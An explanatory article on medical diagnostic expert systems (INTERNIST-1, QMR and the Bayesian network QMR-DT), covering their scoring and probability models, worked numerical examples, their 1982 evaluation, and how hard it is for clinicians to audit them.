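# Large diagnostic Bayesian networks in medicine, from INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT, and whether clinicians could audit them

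## What are diagnostic Bayesian networks, and what would it mean to audit one?

A diagnostic Bayesian network is a computer model of how diseases give rise to findings, which are the symptoms, signs, history items and test results that a doctor can record for a patient. Its builders draw an arrow from each disease to each finding it may cause, and attach probabilities to the diseases and the arrows. A program then uses a patient's findings to work out how probable each disease is. American researchers built several large networks like this in the 1980s and early 1990s. QMR-DT, which covers internal medicine, has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows. Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases of the lymph node.

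Anyone with access to such a model can read all of it. A doctor who wants to check the model's figure for how often a disease causes a finding can look it up on the arrow between them. But Heckerman (2023), who helped build Pathfinder, points out in his memoir *Heckerthoughts* that the model does not contain the probability a user wants, so a program has to compute it. In QMR-DT a finding has about ten arrows on average, so the computation for a patient with thirty findings uses some 300 of these figures at once, and it may be impossible for anyone to check the conclusion even though they can read every figure.

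### Bayes' rule in whole numbers

In an invented example, a disease affects 100 of every 10,000 patients at a clinic. A finding such as a raised blood enzyme appears in 80 of those 100 patients and in 495 (5 percent) of the 9,900 without the disease.

| | Finding positive | Finding negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All patients | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

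A new patient has the raised enzyme, and the doctor knows nothing else about her. She belongs with the 575 patients in the first column. Eighty of those have the disease, so her probability of having it is 80/575, or about 14 percent. Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula, with D for the disease, F for the finding and the vertical bar for "given":

P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not D) × P(not D)]

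= 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

The 1 percent the doctor starts from is the prior probability of the disease, and the 14 percent is its posterior probability. A negative result is also evidence, and it lowers the posterior probability to about 0.2 percent, because only 20 of the 9,425 patients without the raised enzyme have the disease.

In a specialist ward where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same finding turns up in 800 of those 1,000 and in 450 of the other 9,000, so the posterior is 800/1,250, or 64 percent. The disease causes the finding as often as before; only the prior has changed. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, their account of Pathfinder, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) explain why a builder can ask the expert for the chance of the finding given the disease, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance of the disease given the finding.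 The first quantity is a fairly stable property of the disease and is easier for physicians to judge, whereas the second depends on how common that disease and its rivals are. The paper also notes that doctors who do this calculation in their heads often forget the prior.

### A second finding, and what it takes to add it

Suppose the patient also has a rash, which occurs in 60 percent of people with the disease and 20 percent of people without it. A simple way to update the probability is to return to the 575 patients with the raised enzyme and take 60 percent of the 80 who have the disease and 20 percent of the 495 who don't. That leaves 48 patients with the disease and 99 without, so the posterior rises to 48/147, or about 33 percent.

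This step assumes that, among patients with the disease, those with a raised enzyme get the rash as often as those without one, and that the same is true among patients without the disease. Two findings that meet this condition are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the patient has the disease, learning about one finding doesn't change the probability of the other.

When the assumption fails, the error can be large. Suppose the second finding is really the enzyme result again, which the laboratory has reported under another name. Its rates of 80 percent and 5 percent are both accurate. A program that multiplies them in as if they were new evidence keeps 64 of the 80 patients with the disease and about 25 of the 495 without it, and the posterior rises to 72 percent. It should stay at 14 percent, because the doctor has learned nothing new.

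Real cases are less obvious. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991), which introduced QMR-DT, gives one example of findings that are conditionally independent given the disease and one of findings that are not. If a patient's only disease is bronchial adenocarcinoma, a tumour of the airways, then a biopsy that suggests the tumour does not change the chance of blood-streaked sputum (leaving aside bleeding from the biopsy itself). Primary hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the parathyroid glands, raises the level of calcium in the blood, which in turn causes both muscle weakness and constipation. A patient with the disease who is constipated probably has raised calcium, and so is more likely to be weak as well. These two findings would be independent only if the calcium level were also known.

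### What an arrow asserts

Without any assumption of independence, a probability table for N yes-or-no quantities needs 2^N entries, one for each combination, and no expert could supply them for more than a dozen or so quantities. Heckerman recalls that before 1985 researchers in artificial intelligence commonly gave this as a reason to avoid probability altogether, or complained that the only way to avoid such a table was to assume, wrongly, that all symptoms are independent given the disease.

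Bayesian networks (older papers call them belief networks) offer a way between the two. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is an uncertain quantity, such as a disease or a finding. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and each node carries a table of its probabilities for every state of its parents. A node without parents carries a prior. Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

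P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The hyperparathyroidism example makes a network of four nodes, with an arrow from the disease to raised calcium and arrows from raised calcium to weakness and to constipation. A full table for four yes-or-no quantities needs 15 separate numbers, while the network needs seven, one prior for the disease and two numbers each for calcium, weakness and constipation.

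The saving comes from the arrows that the builder leaves out. An arrow means that one quantity may depend directly on another, and the builder has to supply numbers for it. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct dependence. In this network, weakness and constipation tend to occur together across all patients, but the lack of an arrow between them means that they are independent once the calcium level is known. A clinician who checks only the arrows that are drawn will miss these claims of independence.

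An arrow does not have to stand for a cause. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), Lacave and Díez pointed out that a network mathematically represents only dependence and independence, and that a link is causal only when some mechanism connects the two quantities in the world. Builders of medical networks still mostly draw arrows from cause to effect. Heckerman observes that people find causes easy to name, and that a graph drawn along causal lines nearly always represents the independences correctly.

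QMR-DT's graph has one layer of diseases and one of findings, and every arrow runs from a disease to a finding. When several diseases share a finding, the network combines their effects with the noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease present may independently cause the finding, so each arrow needs only one number. The graph has no node for raised calcium as a step between hyperparathyroidism and its symptoms. Shwe and colleagues instead drew weakness and constipation as direct effects of the disease, which they knew was less accurate but used as a first approximation.

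### From INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT

The medical knowledge in QMR-DT is older than the network. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, dates the start of INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh, to 1971 and work on its knowledge base to 1973–74. INTERNIST-1 ranked diseases by a score and was not a Bayesian network. Its successor, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), took over an extended version of the knowledge base in 1985 and ran on personal computers. QMR-DT ("decision theoretic") followed in 1991. Pathfinder was a separate project, though Heckerman worked on both it and QMR-DT. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began Pathfinder in 1983 (Heckerman's memoir gives 1984).

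Shwe and colleagues' reasons for rebuilding the system as a probabilistic model bear directly on whether anyone could check it. They argued that such a model makes explicit the assumptions behind both the knowledge base and the algorithms, and that it rests on the "well-developed and widely understood language of probability". A hospital could also enter its local disease rates. They thought a posterior probability was a more meaningful measure of belief than a score.

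Their claim about assumptions holds up well. The paper goes through its own assumptions one at a time and names diseases for which each is false, including hyperparathyroidism. A critic can do this only when the assumptions are explicit. According to Heckerman and colleagues, scoring schemes such as QMR's relied on conditional independence just as much but obscured the fact.

"Widely understood" is more doubtful. Shwe and colleagues had in mind researchers, who would gain a common vocabulary and could share algorithms. The description may not hold for a practising doctor who tends to forget the prior. Lacave and Díez see a disadvantage in the method itself, because a Bayesian network follows the rules of probability rather than imitating a doctor's thinking, which makes its inferences harder to explain.

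### Three checks

Auditing a diagnostic network means separately checking the stored numbers and links, the calculation, and the reasons for a particular output. Lacave and Díez similarly distinguish explaining a system's knowledge base from explaining its reasoning. Their "reasoning" covers both the calculation and the reasons for an output, but the two are worth separating because a doctor might follow the argument for a diagnosis without being able to redo the arithmetic.

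Readability helps most with checking the stored numbers and links. Miller reprints INTERNIST-1's disease profile for alcoholic hepatitis, which lists the findings that occur in the disease and the ratings for each. Jaundice has a frequency of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, which means that roughly half the patients have it. A liver specialist can compare that with published case series or with her own patients. She can look for numbers that are badly off, but she should not expect close agreement where a number comes from an expert's judgement. As Heckerman remarks, hardly anyone can say that a degree of belief is 0.601 and not 0.599.

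Missing links are harder to find, because a reviewer can see only the links that are there. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers, the physician who led the work, recalls that if a disease profile lacked a finding, the program had to treat it as one that does not occur in the disease. The finding then counted against the correct diagnosis in a patient who had it. Many omissions came to light only through repeated use of the system. The number of links is also an obstacle. At one minute per link, a reviewer would need 679 hours, or about 17 working weeks, to go through QMR-DT's 40,740 links.

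To audit the calculation, a reviewer takes the stored numbers as given and checks whether they imply the posterior on the screen. With one disease and one finding, this takes a minute on paper. In QMR-DT, a patient may have any combination of 534 diseases, and for many realistic cases even a computer could not compute the exact answer in a practical time. Shwe and colleagues therefore estimated the posteriors by random simulation. They warn that after a finite run the estimates may differ significantly from the probabilities the model implies.

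**The reasons for a particular output.** A clinician who questions a diagnosis wants to know which of the patient's findings raised its probability, which lowered it, and whether that makes medical sense. Lacave and Díez cite work on MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, which found that physicians were very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they could not understand how the machine reached it. The stored numbers do not directly show these reasons, because the weight of a finding depends on what else is true of the patient. Heckerman and colleagues give the example of peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, which normally makes appendicitis more likely. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes a serious possibility. Appendicitis then becomes less likely, even though the stored numbers have not changed, because the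 pregnancy would account for the peritonitis. This effect is known as explaining away.

A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. A program that calculates perfectly can rank the wrong disease first if an important link is missing, or if every link is correct but its simulation stops too early. In the hyperparathyroidism case, even if the figures for weakness and constipation are both accurate and the program computes the posterior exactly, it will still treat two effects of one raised calcium level as independent clues, and may give the pair the wrong weight. A specialist checking each number would find nothing to correct. The diagnosis might even be right, because, as Lacave and Díez warn, an incorrect argument can reach a correct answer by accident.

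## How did INTERNIST-1 reach a diagnosis, and what did its evaluation show?

INTERNIST-1 gave each disease a score and then compared the scores. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings it could explain and lost points for whatever did not fit. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives all the point values, so a reader can work out a score by hand.

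### The knowledge base

By 1982 the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work and held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. It also held about 2,600 links between diseases (for example, alcoholic hepatitis can cause kidney failure) and some 6,500 relations between findings (for example, a patient with infrequent periods must be female). The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine.

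Medical students and other volunteers drafted most of the profiles. According to Miller, a volunteer usually spent two to four weeks on one disease and read between 50 and 250 journal articles. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. Myers led a seminar that reviewed each draft. The average profile had 85 findings.

Each finding on a profile has an evoking strength, which rates how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and a frequency, which rates how often patients with the disease have it. A finding's import rates how important it is to explain the finding, and does not depend on the disease. Myers gives a massively enlarged spleen as an example of import 5 and loss of appetite as an example of import 1. The table shows what the ratings mean, with the points for each in brackets.

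| Rating | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finding is too common to point to any disease (+1) | | |
| 1 | Disease is a rare cause of the finding (+4) | Rare in the disease (−1) | Usually unimportant, common in healthy people (−2) |
| 2 | Disease causes a substantial minority of instances (+10) | In a substantial minority of cases (−4) | Can often be ignored, depending on context (−6) |
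| 3 | Disease is the commonest cause, but not overwhelmingly so (+20) | In about half of cases (−7) | Medium importance, may be an unreliable guide to any one disease (−10) |
| 4 | Disease is the overwhelming cause (+40) | In the great majority of cases (−15) | High importance, can rarely be disregarded (−20) |
| 5 | Finding proves the disease (+80) | In essentially all cases (−30) | A final diagnosis must explain it (−40) |

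Loss of appetite shows why a profile needs both evoking strength and frequency. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis lose their appetite, so its frequency is 4, but so do patients with many other diseases, so its evoking strength is 0. In *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, Pople (1982) compares frequency to the probability of the finding given the disease. He compares evoking strength, more loosely, to the probability of the disease given the finding, and notes that it tends to reflect how common each disease is. The prior is therefore mixed into the evoking strengths, and a hospital with unusual disease rates would have had to change them one by one.

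It is not entirely clear how much evidence supported the ratings. In 1982 Miller and colleagues described all three as shorthand for judgement, because the literature mostly lacked real figures. Miller later wrote that the frequencies were firmly based on published cases, while the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians. Evoking strengths are also harder to check than frequencies, because a published series of patients with alcoholic hepatitis shows how many had jaundice, but not how many people with jaundice have alcoholic hepatitis.

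### Working out a score

The user starts by typing in the patient's positive and negative findings, using the program's exact vocabulary. For each positive finding, the program looks up every disease whose profile includes it. It then keeps four lists for each of these diseases:

- positive findings that are on the disease's profile
- findings on the profile that the patient is known not to have
- positive findings that are not on the profile
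- findings on the profile that the user has not yet mentioned

The first list adds points to the score according to evoking strength. The second subtracts points according to frequency, and the third according to import. The fourth does not affect the score, but the program draws its questions from it.

Suppose a patient has Mallory bodies (clumps of damaged protein in liver cells, seen on biopsy), spider angiomata (small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin), jaundice and fever. The published profile for alcoholic hepatitis lists all four. She has not lost her appetite, and she has one other finding, of import 3, that the profile does not list.

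| Finding | Rating that counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory bodies present | Evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| Spider angiomata present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice present | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever present | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Loss of appetite absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Finding not on the profile | Import 3 | −10 |
| **Score for alcoholic hepatitis** | | **10** |

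A doctor can see where the score of 10 comes from. If the patient had lost her appetite, the −15 would become +1 and the score would be 26. If a liver specialist thinks Mallory bodies should have an evoking strength of 4, she can see that this change would raise the score from 10 to 30.

But she can't tell from the 10 how likely alcoholic hepatitis is, and the paper gives no way of converting the score into a probability. She can't compare it with a 10 for another patient either, because the score depends on how many findings the user entered. Even for this patient, it means little without the scores of competing diseases. The program will diagnose alcoholic hepatitis if the closest competitor scores −85, but will rank it below that competitor if the competitor scores 40.

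Miller and colleagues also do not justify the point values, such as why an evoking strength of 3 should earn 20 points and not 15, and they call their algorithms "simple" and "ad hoc". The scoring uses only one of the profile's two numbers for each finding. It counts evoking strength when the finding is present and frequency when it is absent. Bayes' rule uses both how often a finding occurs with the disease and how often it occurs without the disease, whether or not the patient has the finding.

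### Choosing between diseases

A patient may have several diseases at once, so the program can't simply pick the highest-scoring disease and discard the others. It has to determine which diseases are competing explanations of the same findings. The team first hoped to use a fixed classification of diseases, but this allowed each disease only one place. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, belongs both with infections of the liver and with infections of the lymph nodes.

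They replaced the classification with a simple rule. Two diseases are competitors if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them explains alone. Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever, an enlarged liver and joint pain. Disease A explains everything except the joint pain, and disease B explains only the jaundice and the enlarged liver. Adding B to A explains nothing new, so the two are competitors. Disease C explains the jaundice and the joint pain, so A and C together explain more than either does alone. The program therefore treats A and C as diseases the patient might have at the same time.

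The program then checks whether the top disease has any competitors. If it has none, the program diagnoses it immediately, which the team called "concluding" the disease. Otherwise, the program concludes the top disease only if it leads by at least 90 points. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease.

If the lead is too small, the program asks questions. When the top disease is 46 to 89 points ahead, it asks about findings that would strongly suggest that disease. When five or more diseases are within 45 points of the top, it asks about findings that are common in them, since "no" answers may eliminate a few. When two to four diseases are that close, it asks questions meant to separate them. It asks about the patient's history first, then the physical examination and then laboratory tests, and it rescores the diseases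 after each small group of answers.

There is some evidence that requiring a diagnosis to lead its rivals works better than requiring it to reach a fixed score. Pople describes a comparison by Sherman, who tested both methods on 35 cases of birth defects with the same knowledge base. The method modelled on INTERNIST-1 reached the correct syndrome in 34 cases. The other, modelled on an earlier system called the Present Illness Program, did so in 30 and reached a wrong syndrome in two. The differences were not statistically significant, but Sherman explained that children with birth defects often have stray findings or lack expected ones, which can keep the right syndrome below a fixed threshold even when it is far ahead of its rivals.

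Once the program concludes a disease, it removes all the findings on that disease's profile from consideration and starts again with the rest. Diseases linked to the concluded one now get a bonus of 20 points times the link's frequency rating. Alcoholic hepatitis has a link of frequency 3 to micronodal cirrhosis, a form of liver scarring, so concluding the hepatitis gives the cirrhosis 60 points. The program stops when no remaining finding has an import above 2.

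Sometimes INTERNIST-1 runs out of useful questions before any disease has a large enough lead. It then usually lists the remaining candidates in order of score without choosing one. But if it was already trying to confirm a single leading disease, it diagnoses that disease anyway. It cannot withdraw a diagnosis, even if later evidence contradicts it.

### A consultation

Pople's *Internist-I transcript* (1982) records a session about a man with a history of alcoholism who had fever, jaundice and signs of kidney failure. He had also been in contact with small mammals. His doctors had correctly diagnosed leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals.

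The user entered 25 positive findings. The program set aside the contact with animals and began with five liver diseases, including alcoholic hepatitis. Four "no" answers about abdominal pain lowered the scores of the liver diseases, so leptospirosis ranked first, with sarcoidosis the only alternative. A "yes" to shaking chills left leptospirosis as the only candidate, and a positive antibody test was enough to confirm it. The program then returned to the liver and concluded that leptospirosis had affected it too. Finally, it asked at least twenty questions about the kidneys without reaching a conclusion. Pople thought that most experienced physicians would have considered leptospirosis of several organs from the start.

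The transcript shows which findings the program was considering, which it was disregarding and which diseases were competing, but not the scores. A reader can reconstruct some of the scores, assuming that the program used the profile as published. Alcoholic hepatitis explains 14 of the 25 initial findings, which earn it 47 points. The other 11 count against it, but the reader can't work out the total because their import ratings are not in the profile or the transcript.

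The reconstruction also shows that the program could count the same information about pain more than once. Three of the four kinds of pain in the questions are on the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, and the "no" answers lowered its score by 4, 4 and 7 points. If the man had no abdominal pain at all, the program subtracted 15 points for one piece of information.

### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as case conferences. At these conferences an expert, the discussant, works through a case before hearing the pathologist's findings. The team used cases from 1969 because they had not tried any from that year while developing the program. They reviewed the first 42 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. The program received only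 the published findings that the discussant had, and the team did not change the knowledge base during the trial.

The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. A diagnosis counted as definitive if the program or doctor stated it outright, and as tentative if it came first on a list of possibilities that remained unresolved.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
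| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| **Total major diagnoses** | **43** | **43** | **43** |
| Incorrect, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Incorrect, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58 percent), compared with 28 (65 percent) for the clinicians and 35 (81 percent) for the discussants. Its definitive diagnoses were correct about as often as the doctors' were, with 17 of 22 correct, compared with 23 of 31 for the clinicians and 29 of 40 for the discussants. The clinicians, the discussants or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that INTERNIST-1 missed.

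This was a good result for a program that covered more than one narrow area of medicine, but the selection of cases helped it. The team left out 23 of the 42 cases because they involved diseases that the program had no profile for and so could not have named. That was reasonable for a test of the method, but a doctor with a puzzling patient doesn't know in advance whether the right disease is in the program. The team calculated that if the knowledge base covers 75 percent of diagnoses and a patient has three, the chance that it covers all three is only 42 percent.

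Project members also read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the cases, because they had to decide which cases to include. Whoever translated a case into the program's vocabulary may therefore have known the diagnosis, which could have influenced their choice of terms. The paper does not claim that the trial validated INTERNIST-1 for clinical use, and it warns against using case conferences for that purpose.

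### Why the program was not ready for patients

Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. They traced some of its errors to the knowledge base, where a profile lacked a finding or gave it the wrong rating. A specialist could in principle catch these by reading the profile. Other errors came from how the program worked, and correcting individual ratings would not have removed them.

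The program's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance due to liver disease, and used this to explain a low level of potassium in the blood. But low potassium helps to bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for another cause of the low potassium. It didn't, because a disease profile mixes factors that make the disease more likely with the disease's effects, and the program lets a disease it has diagnosed explain both.

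In another of Pople's examples, high pressure in the veins of the liver can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it has first produced varices, swollen veins in the oesophagus. The profile lists both findings but does not record that the vomiting depends on the varices. A specialist might agree with every line and still miss this omission. Without that link, the program can attribute the vomiting to the liver in a patient who has no varices, and then stop searching for the real source of the bleeding.

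The program also counted related findings twice. People with raised conjugated bilirubin (a bile pigment) in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine as well. In the alcoholic hepatitis profile that Miller reprints, each finding has an evoking strength of 2, so together they add 20 points, as many as the Mallory bodies. Miller and colleagues observed that this favours the most common explanation for a group of findings. Pople made the related complaint that many minor findings could draw the program away from a few important ones. On the published scale, twenty findings with an evoking strength of 1 add as many points as one that proves the disease.

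Other errors arose because the program could not represent time, anatomy or severity properly. In one case it could not determine whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour when the patient had pancreatitis. Miller compares two patients with pain in the lower right of the abdomen and fever. One has appendicitis, and the pain moves there over several hours before the fever starts. The other has had both symptoms for a long time because of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The user would enter the same findings for both patients, except that one pain would be acute and the other chronic.

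The program also explained its reasoning poorly to doctors. The editors who reprinted the 1982 paper listed this among the defects that the team had to fix before clinical use. During a session, a doctor could see the competing diseases and the findings under consideration, but not how many points each finding had contributed or why the program was asking a particular question. Myers recalls that students often asked why the program had posed a question. An instructor could tell them, or they could work out a rough reason from the ratings in the knowledge base.

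Miller and colleagues proposed adding intermediate states between diseases and findings. A state called "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", for example, would account for the bilirubin in both the blood and the urine, so the program would count it only once. A disease could explain a finding only if the state that causes the finding was present. Pople pursued this in a successor called CADUCEUS. But according to Miller, Myers had already spent ten years on the existing profiles and said he did not have another hundred years in him to build the new ones.

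### QMR

Miller and Myers instead kept the profiles and changed how doctors used them. A session with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes, and only people with an account on a computer at Stanford could run one. The team had also come to think that most doctors keep some diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case. Their new program, QMR, was meant to help with a doctor's specific question within seconds or a few minutes. *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) describes a knowledge base that by then covered 570 diseases.

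A doctor could use QMR in three ways. As a textbook, it organised and displayed parts of the knowledge base, such as the most common findings in acute intermittent porphyria or the diseases that most resemble gout. As a kind of spreadsheet, it let the doctor combine a few findings and see what might account for them. In Miller's example, a patient had fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR listed 135 possibilities, some of which were combinations of diseases, and ranked subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, first. As a consultant, it could analyse a whole case much as INTERNIST-1 had done.

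QMR could also assess a doctor's proposed diagnosis. It listed the patient's findings that the disease would explain, the expected findings that the patient did not have, and the findings worth checking next. INTERNIST-1 had kept similar lists for every disease in order to calculate its score and choose its questions. With QMR, a doctor could read such lists and judge for herself how well the diagnosis fitted.

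## How does QMR-DT turn disease profiles into a probability model?

QMR-DT keeps INTERNIST-1's disease profiles but replaces its scoring with probability. Shwe and colleagues took the version of the profiles from about 1986 and drew an arrow from each disease to every finding listed in its profile. The 534 diseases have an average of about 76 arrows each.

Not everything in the older knowledge base went into the network.

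| INTERNIST-1 | QMR-DT |
|---|---|
| Finding listed on a disease profile | Arrow from the disease to the finding |
| Frequency | Probability on the arrow |
| Import | Used to set the finding's leak probability |
| Evoking strength | Left out |
| Links between diseases | Left out of the network |
| Relations between findings | Left out |

The priors are new and come mostly from hospital discharge statistics. They make the evoking strengths largely redundant, because how strongly a finding suggests a disease can be calculated from the priors and the arrows using Bayes' rule. The model drops the links between diseases and the relations between findings without replacing them. The program still uses the disease links to choose where its random simulation samples first, but this doesn't change the probabilities that the model implies.

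### The probability of a whole patient

Suppose we state, for one patient, which of the 534 diseases are present and which of the recorded findings are positive. QMR-DT assigns this description a probability by multiplying two groups of numbers:

P(diseases and findings) = [P(d₁) × … × P(d₅₃₄)] × [P(f₁ | diseases) × … × P(fₘ | diseases)]

The first bracket has one factor per disease, which is the prior if the disease is present and one minus the prior if it is absent. The second has one factor for each of the m findings the doctor has recorded. Findings that nobody has asked about are left out of the product, and as Jaakkola and Jordan note in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (1999, reissued 2011), they do not affect the posteriors.

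To find the posterior probability of one disease, a program would sum this product over every combination of diseases that includes it, then divide by the sum over all combinations. There are 2^534 combinations, so the program needs a faster method.

### Combining several causes of one finding

The second bracket requires the probability of a finding for any combination of diseases. Heckerman, in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989, reissued 2013), derives it by imagining a hidden event for each pair of disease and finding, in which the disease causes the finding. If the disease is absent, the event cannot happen. If the disease is present, the event happens with a fixed probability, q, regardless of which other diseases the patient has and whether they cause the finding. The finding is positive if at least one of these events happens.

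In QMR-DT's noisy-OR model, a finding is negative only if every disease present fails to cause it. These failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

The rule still needs a way for a finding to appear when none of its listed diseases is present, for example because a laboratory test gave a false positive. Without one, a single unexplained finding would have a probability of zero, and because the model multiplies everything together, the whole combination of diseases would have a probability of zero too. Heckerman credits the remedy to Henrion's *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (1987, reissued 2013). Each finding gets a leak probability, q₀, which acts like one more cause that is present in every patient:

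P(finding negative | diseases) = (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

with one factor for the leak and one for each disease that is present and has an arrow to the finding. The probability of a positive finding is one minus this product.

Suppose a finding has two possible causes, disease A with a link strength of 0.80 and disease B with 0.20, the values QMR-DT uses for frequencies of 4 and 2. The leak is 0.01. In a patient with both diseases, the probability of the finding is 1 − 0.99 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.84. Adding the link strengths and the leak would give 1.01, which is not a valid probability.

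Now suppose that A affects 1 percent of patients and B affects 10 percent. Among 100,000 patients, the model implies these numbers:

| Diseases present | Patients | Probability of the finding | Patients with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89,100 | 0.01 | 891 |
| A only | 900 | 0.80 | 722 |
| B only | 9,900 | 0.21 | 2,059 |
| Both | 100 | 0.84 | 84 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | | **3,756** |

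A patient with the finding has disease A with a probability of 806/3,756, or 21 percent. If another test then proves that she has B, she is one of the 2,143 patients in the last two rows, and the probability of A falls to 84/2,143, or 4 percent, an effect called explaining away. INTERNIST-1 needed a separate rule to decide which diseases were competitors, but in QMR-DT the competition follows from the probability calculation. It is a matter of degree, since a patient can still have both diseases.

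### What the noisy-OR saves

A finding with k possible causes has 2^k combinations of those causes, so a full probability table needs 2^k numbers. The noisy-OR needs only k link strengths and one leak probability. For a finding with ten possible causes, that is 11 numbers instead of 1,024. QMR-DT as a whole needs 40,740 link strengths, 4,040 leak probabilities and 534 priors (before any adjustment for age and sex). Full tables would need more than four million numbers, and a doctor would have to estimate, for example, how often patients have a headache when they have a particular seven of ten diseases but not the other three.

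This reduction also let QMR-DT reuse the profiles, which rate each disease separately and don't cover combinations of diseases. Shwe and colleagues say that the developers of INTERNIST-1 had implicitly assumed a noisy-OR all along. They cite a personal communication from Miller in 1987, after most of the profiles were written.

The link strength on a QMR-DT arrow is the probability that the disease itself causes the finding, whereas the frequency includes cases with any cause. For a rare finding the two are nearly equal. But suppose that a disease causes headache in 20 percent of patients, and that 15 percent of people would have a headache anyway. In a published series of patients with the disease, 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32 percent, would have a headache. A specialist who compared that figure with the 0.20 on the arrow would mistakenly think the arrow was wrong.

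### Where the assumptions fail

Shwe and colleagues planned to test the simple model first and then repair whichever of its false assumptions did the most damage.

QMR-DT assumes that diseases occur independently of one another, so its graph has no arrows between them. This is reasonable for a heart attack and hyperparathyroidism, but wrong for aortic stenosis and heart failure. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe stenosis makes heart failure much more likely. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have stenosis, 2 percent have heart failure, and 30 percent of those with stenosis also have heart failure. Then 30 patients in every 10,000 have both, but the model implies only two.

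The error can also reverse the effect of a piece of evidence. If stenosis and heart failure both have arrows to breathlessness, and a breathless patient turns out to have stenosis, the model lowers the probability of heart failure because stenosis already explains the symptom. A cardiologist would usually consider heart failure more likely. INTERNIST-1 handled such cases by giving bonus points to linked diseases.

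**Findings are independent once the diseases are known.** This assumption fails for muscle weakness and constipation in hyperparathyroidism, since both come from raised calcium. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with the disease have raised calcium, and that half of those 80 are weak and half are constipated, independently. Then 40 patients are weak, 40 are constipated and 20 are both. QMR-DT has only a probability of 0.40 for each finding and multiplies the two, so it predicts 16 patients with both, which is too low.

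**QMR-DT treats each disease as either present or absent.** Laennec's cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver usually caused by alcohol, ranges from mild to severe. A patient with cirrhosis whose blood clots slowly probably has a severe case, and so is more likely to also have a reduced arterial blood supply in the liver. The model misses this connection because it records only that the cirrhosis is present. Shwe and colleagues point out that even three grades (absent, mild and severe) would remove most of the problem, since the clotting result would add little once the severity was known.

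Findings are also two-valued, which makes measurements hard to represent. The vocabulary has three separate findings for raised SGOT, an enzyme that damaged liver cells release: 40 to 119, 120 to 400, and above 400. The network allows one blood sample to fall in two of these ranges at once. It also has no finding for a normal result, so when Shwe and colleagues tested the system, they entered a normal SGOT by marking the lowest abnormal range as negative. That lowers the probability only of diseases whose profiles list the lowest range, and not of a disease whose profile lists only values above 400. They expected this to matter little, because most profiles list every range.

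Heart murmurs were harder because the older vocabulary has more than 40 kinds of murmur but no general term. To record that a patient had no murmur, the team marked one common kind as negative. Some important diseases don't have that kind on their profiles, so the negative finding had no effect on them.

**The noisy-OR requires diseases to cause a finding by separate routes.** Shwe and colleagues' example of a good fit is blood in the stool. Diverticulitis can cause it by inflaming pouches in the bowel wall, and colon cancer can cause it by killing tissue, which is a largely unrelated process. Their example of a poor fit is muscle weakness, because plasma-cell myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) and hyperparathyroidism both cause it by raising calcium.

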